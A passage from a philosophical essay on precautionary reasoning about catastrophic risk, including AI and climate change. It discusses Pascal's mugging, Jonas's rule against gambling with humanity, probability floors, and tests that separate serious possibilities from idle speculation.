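A similar problem arises with finite numbers. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. Bostrom turned the idea into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, and promises to return the next day and use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the man will keep his promise. His expected gain is a hundred happy days, which is worth much more to him than the money, so he hands over the wallet.

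This is Pascal's mugging. If Pascal had thought the mugger a thousand times less likely to keep his promise, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as many days of life. Pascal should believe bigger promises less, but this protects him only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. It may not fall that fast, because a man who could add a quadrillion days to someone's life by magic could probably add ten quadrillion almost as easily.

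The mugging story is a puzzle about Pascalian reasoning, in which an enormous stake decides the choice no matter how small its probability. Neither author concludes that we should pay muggers.

### Does Jonas's rule have the same faults?

Jonas himself compared his rule with Pascal's wager. Pascal's gambler gives up something finite for a chance of infinite happiness, whereas Jonas tells us not to risk an infinite loss for a finite gain. He thought Pascal's wager was a bad bet because, if there is no afterlife, the gambler has given up the pleasures of his only life for nothing, and even a short life is infinitely valuable compared with nothing. Jonas thought his own rule escaped this objection because it forbids bets that could leave us with nothing. He also presented it as a duty, while Pascal appealed to the gambler's self-interest.

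These differences don't solve the problem with infinite values. If human extinction is infinitely bad, anything with the slightest chance of leading to it has an infinitely bad expected value. That includes banning a technology, as well as everyday activities such as going out to eat.

Rendall therefore defends Jonas's rule while treating the end of humanity as a finite loss, though one far worse than any disaster in recorded history. A one-in-ten chance of it is then much worse than a one-in-a-million chance, and we can compare the danger of a technology with the danger of banning it.

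Rendall develops this view from a dispute between two climate economists. Martin Weitzman warned of a small chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming, and suggested that it could dominate a cost-benefit analysis. William Nordhaus replied that people who reasoned this way would "likely drown in a sea of anxiety" about infinitely bad outcomes. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant a loss that was very large but not infinite, and that it can be reasonable to base a policy on a small chance of such a loss.

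Rendall illustrates this with an example adapted from Weitzman. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of a house fire at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 1,000. You think the first is 60 per cent likely to be right and the second 40 per cent. An insurance policy costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you followed only the adviser you trusted more, you would value the policy at $50 and refuse it. But your own probability should combine both estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. That gives 0.046 per cent, which makes the policy worth $230, so you should buy it.

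The gloomier adviser's view decides what you should do, even though you think she is probably wrong. This is close to Jonas's advice to listen more to the prophecy of doom. But her view doesn't prevail automatically, as the possibility of God does in Pascal's wager. If you thought she was only 20 per cent likely to be right, the cover would be worth $140, so you should refuse it.

Jonas wanted a ban on gambling with humanity, and calculations of this kind can't support one in every case. Rendall therefore treats the ban as a rule of thumb. People often get better results by following a rule than by calculating each time. For instance, a driver may decide never to drive after drinking, because her estimates of the risk will be least reliable when she most wants to get home. Governments that weighed each gamble with humanity separately might take such gambles too lightly, so Rendall would rule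 them all out. He points out that Jonas himself called the priority of doom over bliss a "pragmatic rule".

This is a sensible defence, but it changes Jonas's claim. Jonas allowed no exceptions, whereas people can abandon a rule of thumb when following it would clearly do more harm than good, and an optimist about AI will say AI is such a case. Anyone defending the rule also has to show that the gambles it bans are bad bets on the whole, which requires at least rough probabilities. Rendall accepts this, and thinks a rational person must use the best estimates she has.

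Rendall also has to keep the rule narrow. Jonas forbade risking the "essence" of humanity as well as its survival, and counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. A rule that broad might forbid nearly everything. Rendall would apply it only to a few truly apocalyptic dangers, and in 2017 he named climate change and thermonuclear war.

### When the precaution could cause the disaster

Neil Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle is a secular version of the many-gods problem. In an example Rendall takes from him, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, which brings to power militarist governments that start a nuclear war. Someone could tell the same story about a halt to AI, beginning with the collapse of the technology companies. If any imaginable route to catastrophe were enough to forbid an act, both developing AI and halting it would be forbidden.

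Rendall replies that we don't have equal reason to fear both. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous, but nobody has comparable evidence that cutting emissions leads to nuclear war. The reply is convincing for Manson's example, but it works only if the precaution's own dangers are far-fetched.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that precautions against AI could increase the danger in a much less far-fetched way. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so we shouldn't give her the chalk.

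They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be. Third, safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure. Fourth, we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

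Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could be good enough to prevent failure altogether, because every measure depends on people who make mistakes, such as programmers and regulators. They also think safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as a smaller target is harder to hit with a dart, while destruction needs no such precision. If developers use AI to strengthen their defences, its power to protect may grow along with its power to harm. But its power to harm could still exceed its power to protect for a while, and the later that happened, the more damage AI could do.

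An example shows how much they are asking of safety measures. Suppose an AI system without safety measures is certain to fail early and kill 10,000 people. With the measures, it has an even chance of never failing, but if it fails, it will be more powerful by then and will kill ten million. The measures halve the chance of failure but raise expected deaths from 10,000 to five million. To lower expected deaths, the measures would have to bring the chance of failure below one in a thousand.

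But this comparison leaves out what happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will be much worse, because it will be the one on the town, but we should obviously still save the village. They accept this, but reply that the course of events is less certain with AI, because an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one.

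That answer fits badly with the rest of the paper's argument. If people respond to the early disaster with better safety measures, those measures should, by the same reasoning, make the next failure worse. The early disaster is much more certain to help if people stop developing the technology, but the paper calls it somewhat naive to expect a failure to end development for good, even one more serious than we would get without safety measures.

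The argument is a stronger objection to some precautions than to others. Cappelen and colleagues worry about measures that let developers go on to build more powerful systems, for instance because AI that seems safe attracts more money. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. A halt would keep AI systems from becoming more powerful, and they name a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument. A follower of Jonas could therefore accept much of what they say, but she could no longer assume that a measure is cautious because it is called a safety measure.

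### Two meanings of "tiny"

People who call precaution about AI a Pascal's wager may mean that the risk of catastrophe is tiny. They may also mean that, however large the risk is, one person's actions will hardly change it.

The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* answers the first charge. Its author asked people working in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years, and got answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. None of them gave a tiny probability and justified the work by the number of future lives at stake. The author's own guess is perhaps 1 per cent, and people routinely plan for events that likely.

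These estimates may be much too high, and the essayist suspects some groupthink. But "Pascalian" describes how someone gets from a probability to a decision. A woman who puts the risk at 10 per cent and wants strict regulation is reasoning in the ordinary way, even if the true risk is one in a billion. Her critics should argue that she is wrong about AI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a case that is even less like Pascal's wager, because they don't ask anyone to act on a remote chance. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that we should expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Someone who thought extinction a hundred times less likely than they do would still put the chance at nearly 1 per cent.

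High estimates of the risk don't refute the second charge. A reader who works in AI safety commented on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small, even if the risk is large. A job in AI safety could then be a Pascalian gamble even for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent.

Whether it is depends on how small the influence is and whom we count. The essay mentions a future of septillions of beings, and a septillion is a one followed by 24 zeros. The table compares that future with the roughly eight billion people alive now:

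| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting a septillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10 sextillion |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 100 quadrillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a sextillion | Almost none | 1,000 |

In the first two rows, the people alive now are reason enough to act. In the last two, the case depends completely on the septillion future people, which makes the reasoning Pascalian. That number is a guess. Someone with a high p(doom) should think such a future less likely than an optimist does, because humanity has to survive to reach it.

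Most people who work on AI risk would presumably place themselves closer to the second row than the fourth. If 100,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would have lowered it by an average of one in ten million. But nobody has shown that work on AI risk lowers it by that much, or that one more person would contribute the average amount. Someone who doubts her influence may reasonably choose other work.

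The second charge has less force against a government. While it held, a worldwide halt to advanced AI would remove most of the danger from new systems, even though one citizen's vote for it hardly counts. A government acting alone might have only a small effect on the risk, because companies elsewhere could carry on.

### What a probability floor costs

Followers of Jonas can't reply that p(doom) is far from tiny, because they want to act without saying how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a stranger tells a government that he will destroy humanity by magic unless it shuts down all its power stations. If the mere possibility of humanity's end were enough to justify precaution, the government would have to obey. The stranger wouldn't even need to threaten an enormous number of victims, because Jonas tells the government to treat the danger as certain.

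The government could refuse by adopting a probability floor and ignoring any danger less likely than that. If the floor is one in a million, it can ignore the stranger. But it must then estimate whether the risk from AI is above one in a million, and Jonas's rule was meant to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

If the floor is low, such as one in a million, a very rough estimate may be enough. The superforecasters' median is 3,800 times higher than that, so the risk would still be above the floor even if they had exaggerated it a thousandfold. If the floor were nearer 1 per cent, the government would again have to decide whose figures to trust.

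In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues for a probability floor, below which we should treat outcomes as if they had no chance of happening, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, people who always maximise expected value can end up poor and close to death for the sake of prizes they will almost certainly never get, which is a good description of what is wrong with paying Pascal's mugger.

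But a floor also has strange results. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. That seems a good trade. He then offers a ticket for a hundred years, with 99.9 per cent of the previous ticket's chance of working, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but it has less than one chance in a sextillion of working, and she dies that night.

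Each trade looked sensible, but together they were a disaster. Someone with a floor of one in a million would escape by refusing trade 13,809, the first to take the probability below the floor. But that ticket offers ten times as many years as the one she holds and is only a thousandth less likely to work. It is hard to see why she should accept 13,808 trades and refuse the next one. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of valuing gambles must either approve reckless bets like this one, sometimes turn down a huge gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

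Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) raises further objections to refusing such bets. He argues that someone who always refuses them must either make decisions that are absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or treat gambles with the same structure differently. Her choices may also depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well life went in some distant civilisation. Wilkinson concludes that it may be better to accept the reckless bets. Most people will find that harder to believe than the case for a floor, but he shows that a floor also has consequences that are hard to accept.

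For AI policy, the more practical problem is how to divide up the danger. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent, and analysts split it into 20,000 detailed scenarios, each with a chance of one in two million. Every scenario falls below a floor of one in a million, so a government that carelessly applied the floor to each one separately would ignore a danger it would have acted on as a whole.

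Anyone who ignores risks below a probability floor should first add together the probabilities of the different catastrophe scenarios, and must also decide what period to cover. A yearly risk of one in 2,000 is below a floor of one in 1,000, yet it comes to about 5 per cent over a century. Rendall (2022) makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, arguing that states can't sustain it indefinitely and that analysts shouldn't focus on the low probability of war in the short run. Likewise, if a company releases a new AI model every few months, the risk from each release could fall below the floor while the total risk keeps growing.

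### Requiring grounds instead of a number

Jonas can avoid the dilemma because he requires the possibility to be well-grounded. A government can dismiss the stranger who threatens to destroy humanity by magic because he offers no mechanism or evidence. It does not need to estimate the probability that he is telling the truth. If he makes a bigger threat, the government has no more reason to believe him. Manson's story about emissions cuts fails in the same way. Each step is imaginable, but nobody has given a reason to expect one step to follow another.

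This also explains why the standard of evidence shouldn't keep falling as the possible harm grows. It may be reasonable to act on fairly modest grounds when the possible harm is very great. But if there are no grounds, we can just as easily imagine the precaution causing the same harm, so the size of the harm gives us no reason to prefer taking the precaution to forgoing it, or the reverse.

Someone who calculates expected values could object that two imagined dangers are unlikely to be exactly equal. Rendall adapts an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts attract visitors from space. The visitors might destroy the earth or save it from some other threat, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two chances cancelled out. Rendall asks whether a faint hunch favouring one side should then decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*. He admits that the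 question seems absurd but doesn't think we should reject it out of hand.

Even if we care only about expected value, we have reason to distrust such hunches. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes the optimiser's curse, which affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose a foundation compares a hundred projects that would each save ten lives. Its estimates are close to ten for the well-studied projects, but may be a thousand times too high or too low for the speculative ones. The project with the highest estimate will almost certainly be a speculative one that the foundation has greatly overrated. Someone who acts on whichever faint possibility seems to have the largest stakes is likely to make the same mistake, so it makes sense to give little weight to estimates with no evidence behind them.

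Requiring grounds, like setting a probability floor, still means drawing a line somewhere, because grounds come in degrees, and two cases on either side of the line may be almost equally well supported. But a person can judge which side AI falls on by examining the proposed mechanisms and the evidence for each step, whereas to apply a floor she first has to turn all of that into a probability.

Good grounds for thinking a catastrophe is possible also can't always replace a probability. The possibility that a large asteroid will end human life is as well-grounded as any, but if scientists knew that the chance of such an impact in the next century was one in a million, it would be foolish to treat it as certain and reorganise the world economy around preventing it. We should use a reliable probability when we have one, even under a rule that starts from possibilities. The case for acting on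 grounds alone is strongest under deep uncertainty.

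## What separates a serious possibility from idle speculation?

Jonas wanted us to act on well-founded warnings and ignore fearful fantasies, but he didn't say how to tell them apart. Philosophers have since proposed several tests, and two examples help compare them. In one, television signals that leak into space attract hostile aliens, a version of the broadcasting story that Rendall took from Elster. In the other, greenhouse gases cause extreme warming. Most people worry about the warming and laugh at the aliens, so a test that can't separate the two is of little use.

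### Imaginable, or consistent with what we know?

The weakest test is whether we can conceive of the danger. An alien invasion passes this test, and so does a stranger's threat to destroy humanity by magic. The test also favours dangers that make good stories. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) notes that psychologists have found that people think an event more probable the more easily they can imagine it. Most of us can picture an invasion much more easily than a change in the reflectiveness of clouds.

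Epistemic possibility, or consistency with what we know, is a stricter test. It excludes the magician but not the aliens, since no law of physics rules out life elsewhere or a very long journey. For dangers from technology, we can tighten the test by requiring technical possibility, which Nordmann distinguishes from physical possibility in *If and Then* (2007). Something is physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, but technically possible only if people can build it. But nobody knows what people will be able to build. King, Whitaker and Jones note in *Speculative Ethics* that scientists once declared the cloning of mammals impossible.

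"Consistent with what we know" is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody has found a contradiction, or that somebody has shown there is none. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz argues that both readings cause problems when we forecast what could happen without knowing how likely it is. Forecasters who list only the outcomes they have shown to fit their knowledge leave out dangers that nobody has studied, but if they list everything that hasn't been refuted, they include any story that nobody has bothered to refute. Betz recommends distinguishing between these kinds of possibility.

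His advice gives us a small reason to treat the two examples differently. When a climate model produces extreme warming, researchers learn that such warming is consistent with the physics they built into the model. Nobody can show this for hostile aliens, because we know almost nothing about who might be out there. But even showing that an outcome is consistent with what we know gives us only a weak reason to act, since a hundred heads in a row is also consistent with everything we know about coins.

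### A mechanism with evidence for its steps

We need an account of how the harm would happen before we can judge a threat by David Resnik's plausibility criteria, which include explanatory power and analogy with known cases.

The alien story has a mechanism. Signals leave the earth, and somebody detects them, decides to come, manages the journey and turns out to be hostile. We know the signals leave, and there is a historical analogy for the last step, since powerful human societies have often destroyed weaker ones they discovered. But there is no evidence that anybody is near enough to hear us or could get here. The disaster needs every step, so good evidence for the first and last can't make up for having none for the steps between them.

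The case for warming has no such gap. In 1861 the physicist John Tyndall told the Royal Society that carbon dioxide absorbs surprising amounts of radiation. Scientists have since measured its concentration rising along with the temperature. They also know of processes that amplify warming. Melting ice uncovers darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Scientists are uncertain how far these processes will go, and evidence for two degrees of warming is not automatically evidence for ten. Someone who warns of extreme warming has to support the additional steps too, but there are observations that bear on each one.

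Requiring proof before taking a threat seriously is too strict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, which regulators tolerated because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Resnik asks for less than proof, but he doesn't say how well a threat must meet his criteria, so two reasonable people could apply them to the same threat and disagree.

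### Shue's stricter test

The philosopher Henry Shue sets a more definite standard in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015). He argues that we ought to act promptly if the possible losses are massive, if they pass a "threshold likelihood", and if preventing them doesn't cost too much. They pass the threshold if scientists understand the mechanism well and can see that the conditions for it are accumulating. Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". Once a danger has met it, he would "ignore entirely questions of probability". He stresses that an unknown probability isn't necessarily small.

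Greenhouse gases were Shue's own example. Scientists understand how these gases warm the planet, and every year of heavy emissions adds to them. An alien invasion fails the test because nobody understands what mechanism would cause it. Television signals have been accumulating in space for decades, but unless we know what would bring aliens here, we can't say whether more signals make an invasion more likely.

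The test works less well for dangers that arrive suddenly. A laboratory might keep a single sample of a deadly virus in a freezer for thirty years. Nothing accumulates, but one leak could start a pandemic.

Even when a danger builds gradually, the visible signs can come too late to prevent it. Shue discusses the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse would raise sea levels around the world. The glaciologist J. H. Mercer suggested in 1978 that its loss would probably be the first disastrous result of continuing to burn fossil fuels. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did not consider a collapse likely in this century. In 2014 researchers published observations that Shue takes to show that the collapse has begun, can't be stopped, and will probably take another two or three hundred years. He is more confident than one of the papers he cites, whose title says only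 that collapse is "potentially under way". If he is right, the last chance to prevent the collapse passed before most people knew there was one. One of the papers suggests that the ice may have started thinning several decades before 1996.

Shue uses this history to argue for acting as soon as a danger meets his conditions. It also shows that we shouldn't always wait until a danger meets them. In the middle of the twentieth century, nobody could have pointed to the thinning ice, and a government that insisted on seeing it before acting would have missed its chance. Shue can accept this because he claims only that his conditions are sufficient for a duty to act, so a danger that doesn't meet them may still deserve precaution.

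He still gives probability a role, writing that we should keep reducing the danger until the cost becomes inordinate or we find compelling evidence that its probability is low. Jonas, who ruled out gambling with humanity at any odds, would not have accepted low probability as a reason to stop.

### Does the argument work equally well in reverse?

Each test so far involves looking at a danger by itself. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Sven Ove Hansson compares it with other possibilities. He starts from the problem that anyone can produce an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. For instance, almost anything a government does, including nothing, could provoke a social conflict that ends in war, so this possibility doesn't help it choose what to do. Hansson proposes two tests for finding the possibilities that do help.

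To apply the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same technology could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. Suppose someone opposes nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of atoms, because it could lead to insect-sized flying robots that armies would use for attacks. Hansson replies that armies could equally use them as spies. If countries are less likely to fight when they have reliable information about each other, the robots might prevent wars. He doesn't claim to know which effect would be greater. The test is meant to make people look for opposing possibilities, because otherwise they tend to consider only the ones that somebody has already mentioned or that suit their own view.

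The test of alternative causes is to check whether an equally bad result is just as plausible without the technology. For example, critics have warned that nanotechnology could widen the gap between those who have access to it and those who don't. Hansson answers that any useful new technology could widen such a gap, including whichever one was funded instead. The gap may be a good reason to share technology more fairly, but it isn't a reason to reject nanotechnology in particular.

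The alien scenario fails both tests. If we are only imagining visitors, they might as easily cure our diseases as kill us. Turning off our transmitters also wouldn't hide us. We can't recall the signals we have already sent, and a distant astronomer with a good enough telescope could detect the oxygen that living things have been putting into the atmosphere for more than two billion years.

Extreme warming from greenhouse gas emissions counts as a serious possibility. Emissions might also prevent the next ice age, but ice ages develop over thousands of years, so later generations would have plenty of time to respond. Nobody has comparable grounds for expecting extreme warming in the next few centuries if emissions stop.

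Passing Hansson's tests doesn't make a danger serious, because they only remove arguments that fail. But Hansson thinks a mere possibility is sometimes enough to justify precaution. In his example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. According to Hansson, the visitor should listen even though there is no reason at all to believe that the pistol is loaded.

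The visitor should put the pistol down, but he has more evidence of danger than Hansson allows. People make pistols to fire bullets, everyone knows that a bullet to the head can kill, and people have died because they were sure that a gun was empty. If the visitor had picked up a teacup and someone had warned him that it could explode, he could reasonably have ignored the warning. So the pistol is better described as a well-understood danger that is probably absent. The decision is easy because the visitor gives up nothing by putting the pistol down.

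### How much would have to change?

The two rivals to the standard account of risk offer a different way to pick out serious dangers. On Pritchard's modal account, set out in *Risk* (2015), a danger is greater the less the world would have to change for it to happen. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of an old car that is always on the brink of breaking down, because only one worn part has to give way. A meteorite could also crush the car, but much more would have to change for that to happen.

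Pritchard supports his account by comparing two imaginary bombs. One will explode in a populated area if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery draw. The other will explode if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen says a sentence in Polish during her next public speech. He stipulates that each has a one in fourteen million chance of exploding. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier, because it would explode if a few balls fell slightly differently.

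Ebert and his co-authors put the two cases to 105 people. Participants tended to prefer facing the strange chain of events, as Pritchard would expect, though most judged the risks equal. But they may have had this preference because they didn't believe the stipulated odds. A bookmaker offered the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a minor team drawing Manchester City in the cup and winning by ten goals. If the three events were independent and each was that unlikely, the chance of all three would be one in 125 billion. Someone who preferred the second bomb for this reason would still be thinking about probability.

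The modal account has a more serious fault under deep uncertainty. How much the world would have to change depends on what it is already like, which we don't know. An invasion might require hardly any change if a hostile civilisation is listening from a nearby star, but an enormous one if nobody is out there. Similarly, extreme warming could be close if clouds amplify the effect of greenhouse gases, but if they dampen it, extreme warming would need a different climate system and count as remote. Scientists have to study clouds to find out which is true, and the modal account adds nothing to their findings.

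Ebert and colleagues propose a normic account, which avoids this problem because it depends on our evidence. On this view, a risk is greater the more normal it would be, given what we know, for the harm to happen. An event is abnormal if it would need special explanation. For example, a breakdown needs more explanation in a new car serviced the day before than in an old one. By this standard the aliens are a small risk, because their arrival would overturn much of what we expect. Extreme warming after a century of heavy emissions would need far less explanation. An unprecedented event can still count as normal. Nobody had exploded an atomic bomb before July 1945, but the physicists who designed it had a theory that led them to expect an explosion.

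Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, uses the normic account to explain which risks we may ignore when we make a decision, a task for which Monton wanted a probability floor. But the account gives odd results for both very unlikely and quite likely dangers. No lottery draw is more abnormal than another, so the lottery bomb counts as a considerable risk, even if the odds are one in a trillion. A danger with many possible causes, each of them abnormal, can look much too small. Ebert and his co-authors describe "checklist reasoning", in which we conclude that the risk of being late for work is low because the risks of a breakdown and of a traffic jam are each low. This inference is valid on the normic account but not for probabilities. Suppose a machine has a hundred parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing today, and stops if any part fails. Each failure would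 be abnormal, so a stoppage would be too, although its probability is 63 per cent.

*Three conceptions of risk* argues against both theories, and these examples support its argument. The normic account is still useful for asking, about each step in a mechanism, whether we would be at a loss to explain it if it happened or whether our best theories would have led us to expect it.

### From "if" to "then"

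Nordmann's broader complaint is that people discussing future technology start a sentence with "if" and something that may never be possible, then treat it as inevitable by the end of the sentence. One can legitimately say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann objects when people move from this to claiming that those who doubt such research today are accomplices to murder.

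A trend can make it easy to mistake speculation for a serious possibility. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through brain signals in 2002, and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. The minutes included a projection that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doesn't deny that the patients benefited, but he objects that nobody gave a reason to expect progress to continue at that rate, and that spelling out letters by concentration may be a different kind of task from transmitting thoughts.

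Nordmann also attacks an argument of Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom wrote that any forecast of 2050 that leaves out human-level AI makes a big assumption that could be false, so we should consider the possibility that people will build it by then. Nordmann reads this to mean that we should take anything seriously unless we are sure it is impossible, and he compares it to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. This is unfair to Bostrom, who asked people to consider a possibility and didn't say that the mere lack of a disproof was a reason to act on it. But Nordmann is right that the person who wants action should produce the evidence. He contrasts such arguments with the debate about global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then asked what they could do about it.

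In his view, speculation also uses up scarce ethical attention. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, repeat the warning for nanotechnology. King and colleagues agree. They think the fear that tiny self-copying machines would turn the world into "grey goo" probably took up attention that would have been better directed at whether the particles in actual products were toxic.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. King and colleagues, who disagree with her, report that she begins with the importance of thought experiments in philosophy, which can be useful even if they describe something that could never happen. She also argues that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance about where their work is going. By the time a technology is certain, it may be hard to change. She calls speculation a red herring and thinks ethicists should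 concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which can include preparing for something unlikely if it would be bad enough.

Roache is right that people should be free to study dangers for which there isn't yet good evidence, because otherwise nobody would ever collect the evidence. But her standard is too low for deciding what to restrict. If very bad outcomes deserve preparation even when they are highly unlikely, and we require no grounds for taking them seriously, anyone could justify a restriction by inventing a bad enough outcome, which is the problem of Pascal's mugger.

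The disagreement shrinks once we ask what the speculation is for. Little is lost if a few researchers spend a year on a strange possibility, so almost any coherent idea might qualify. Banning a technology sacrifices far more, so a government needs far better grounds for it. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School makes a similar point about ethics, arguing that imaginary, idealised technologies can teach us something about moral theory but can't support practical recommendations.

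### Is "well grounded" just another name for "probable"?

A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as credences and revises them as evidence comes in, will suspect that these tests are about probability. On this view, evidence for a danger is whatever ought to raise our credence in it. A step with good support is one that has a decent chance of happening, and multiplying the chances of the steps gives the chance of the disaster. Someone who finds warming better grounded than the aliens would presumably also pay more for a ticket worth $100 if the warming happens than for one worth $100 if the aliens come, assuming she could collect on either. The highest price she would pay for each ticket reveals her credence in that outcome, even if she says she doesn't have one.

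The Bayesian can add that support for each step doesn't guarantee much support for the whole sequence. If a disaster needs ten steps and each has a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of the disaster is only 0.6 per cent. Someone who checked the steps one at a time and found each more likely than not could easily overlook this.

But a possibility can be well grounded and still very improbable. We understand the mechanism of Pritchard's lottery bomb perfectly, and it will almost certainly not explode. People can also assign a high probability on weak grounds, as when someone gives even odds of drawing red from an urn of unknown contents. For probabilities with such weak grounds, *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) favors a separate measure of possibility, which sets an upper limit on a probability when the probability is uncertain.

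Bayes's rule also shows how people can agree about the grounds for a hypothesis without agreeing on its probability. Under the rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. People can agree on that strength but start from different odds, and so reach different probabilities.

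Suppose two neighbours see a broken back window and mud on the floor, and agree that these are a thousand times more likely if there has been a burglar than if there hasn't. One of them had put the odds of a burglary that night at 1 to 10,000, and now puts them at 1 to 10. The other thought burglaries were rarer and started at 1 to a million, and now puts the odds at 1 to 1,000. Their odds still differ by a factor of 100, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

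This is a good answer to the claim that "well grounded" simply means "probable", but it still relies on probability. The strength of evidence is a ratio of two probabilities, and for a new technology nobody can measure it as precisely as the neighbours pretend to. Whether to call the police also depends on the probability each neighbour started with. If the second neighbour had good crime statistics to support his starting probability of one in a million, he would be justified in worrying less. When neither neighbour has such statistics, their starting probabilities are guesses, and the evidence in front of them is the best guide they have.

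The IPCC's third report, published in 2001, gave no probabilities for warming over the coming century because no method of calculating them was widely enough accepted. Other researchers calculated ranges anyway. One group was 90 per cent confident that the planet would warm by between 1.1 and 4.5 degrees from 1990 to 2100, and another gave a range of 1.7 to 4.9. The scientists disagreed about the numbers, and about whether to give any, but they agreed that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that the warming could be large. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) warns against quantifying uncertainty without justification, and also against overlooking relevant possibilities and so underestimating how uncertain we are.

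Hansson saw that his tests might bring probabilities in "through the backdoor", because they involve judging whether one effect is at least as plausible as another. He answers that an argument also fails if we can't tell which effect is more plausible, so his tests don't require measuring the plausibility of either. Similarly, a traveller can tell that her suitcase is heavier than her book without knowing what either weighs, and may be unable to say which of two suitcases is heavier. A Bayesian needs her to be able to compare the plausibility of all possibilities, because otherwise her opinions won't determine a unique probability for each one, even though the comparisons she can make are sound.

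A follower of Jonas should therefore accept that she needs some sense of how likely a danger is. If she thinks there is strong evidence for every step, and knows of no reliable figure to the contrary, she can't also believe that the chance is one in a trillion. She can still claim, more modestly, that people who will never agree on a probability may be able to agree that there are good grounds for taking a danger seriously.

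### The tests that survive

Conceivability lets in too much, and the modal account needs knowledge that we don't have under deep uncertainty. What remains is a list of four conditions for a serious possibility:

1. Someone can describe how the disaster would happen, and no step contradicts what we know.
2. There is positive evidence for every step that the disaster depends on, and it is stronger the more steps there are.
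3. The evidence doesn't equally support an opposite effect of the same importance, or the same disaster without the technology.
4. No reliable estimate shows that the disaster is too unlikely to matter.

Hostile aliens fail the second and third conditions, and extreme warming meets all four. There is no exact point at which evidence becomes good enough for the second condition, so some cases will stay in dispute. The list leaves out Shue's criterion that the conditions for a disaster be accumulating, because some disasters happen without that warning. Where we can see those conditions accumulating, we have a reason to act quickly.

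## How were earlier unproven dangers judged?

Before the debate about AI, people had to judge other dangers that nobody had observed. Physicists asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and later whether a particle collider would destroy the earth. European governments asked whether feeding antibiotics to healthy farm animals was making those drugs ineffective for sick people. In each case somebody could describe how the harm might happen, which is the first thing a serious possibility needs, and people argued about whether the description was right.

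### Would an atomic bomb ignite the air?

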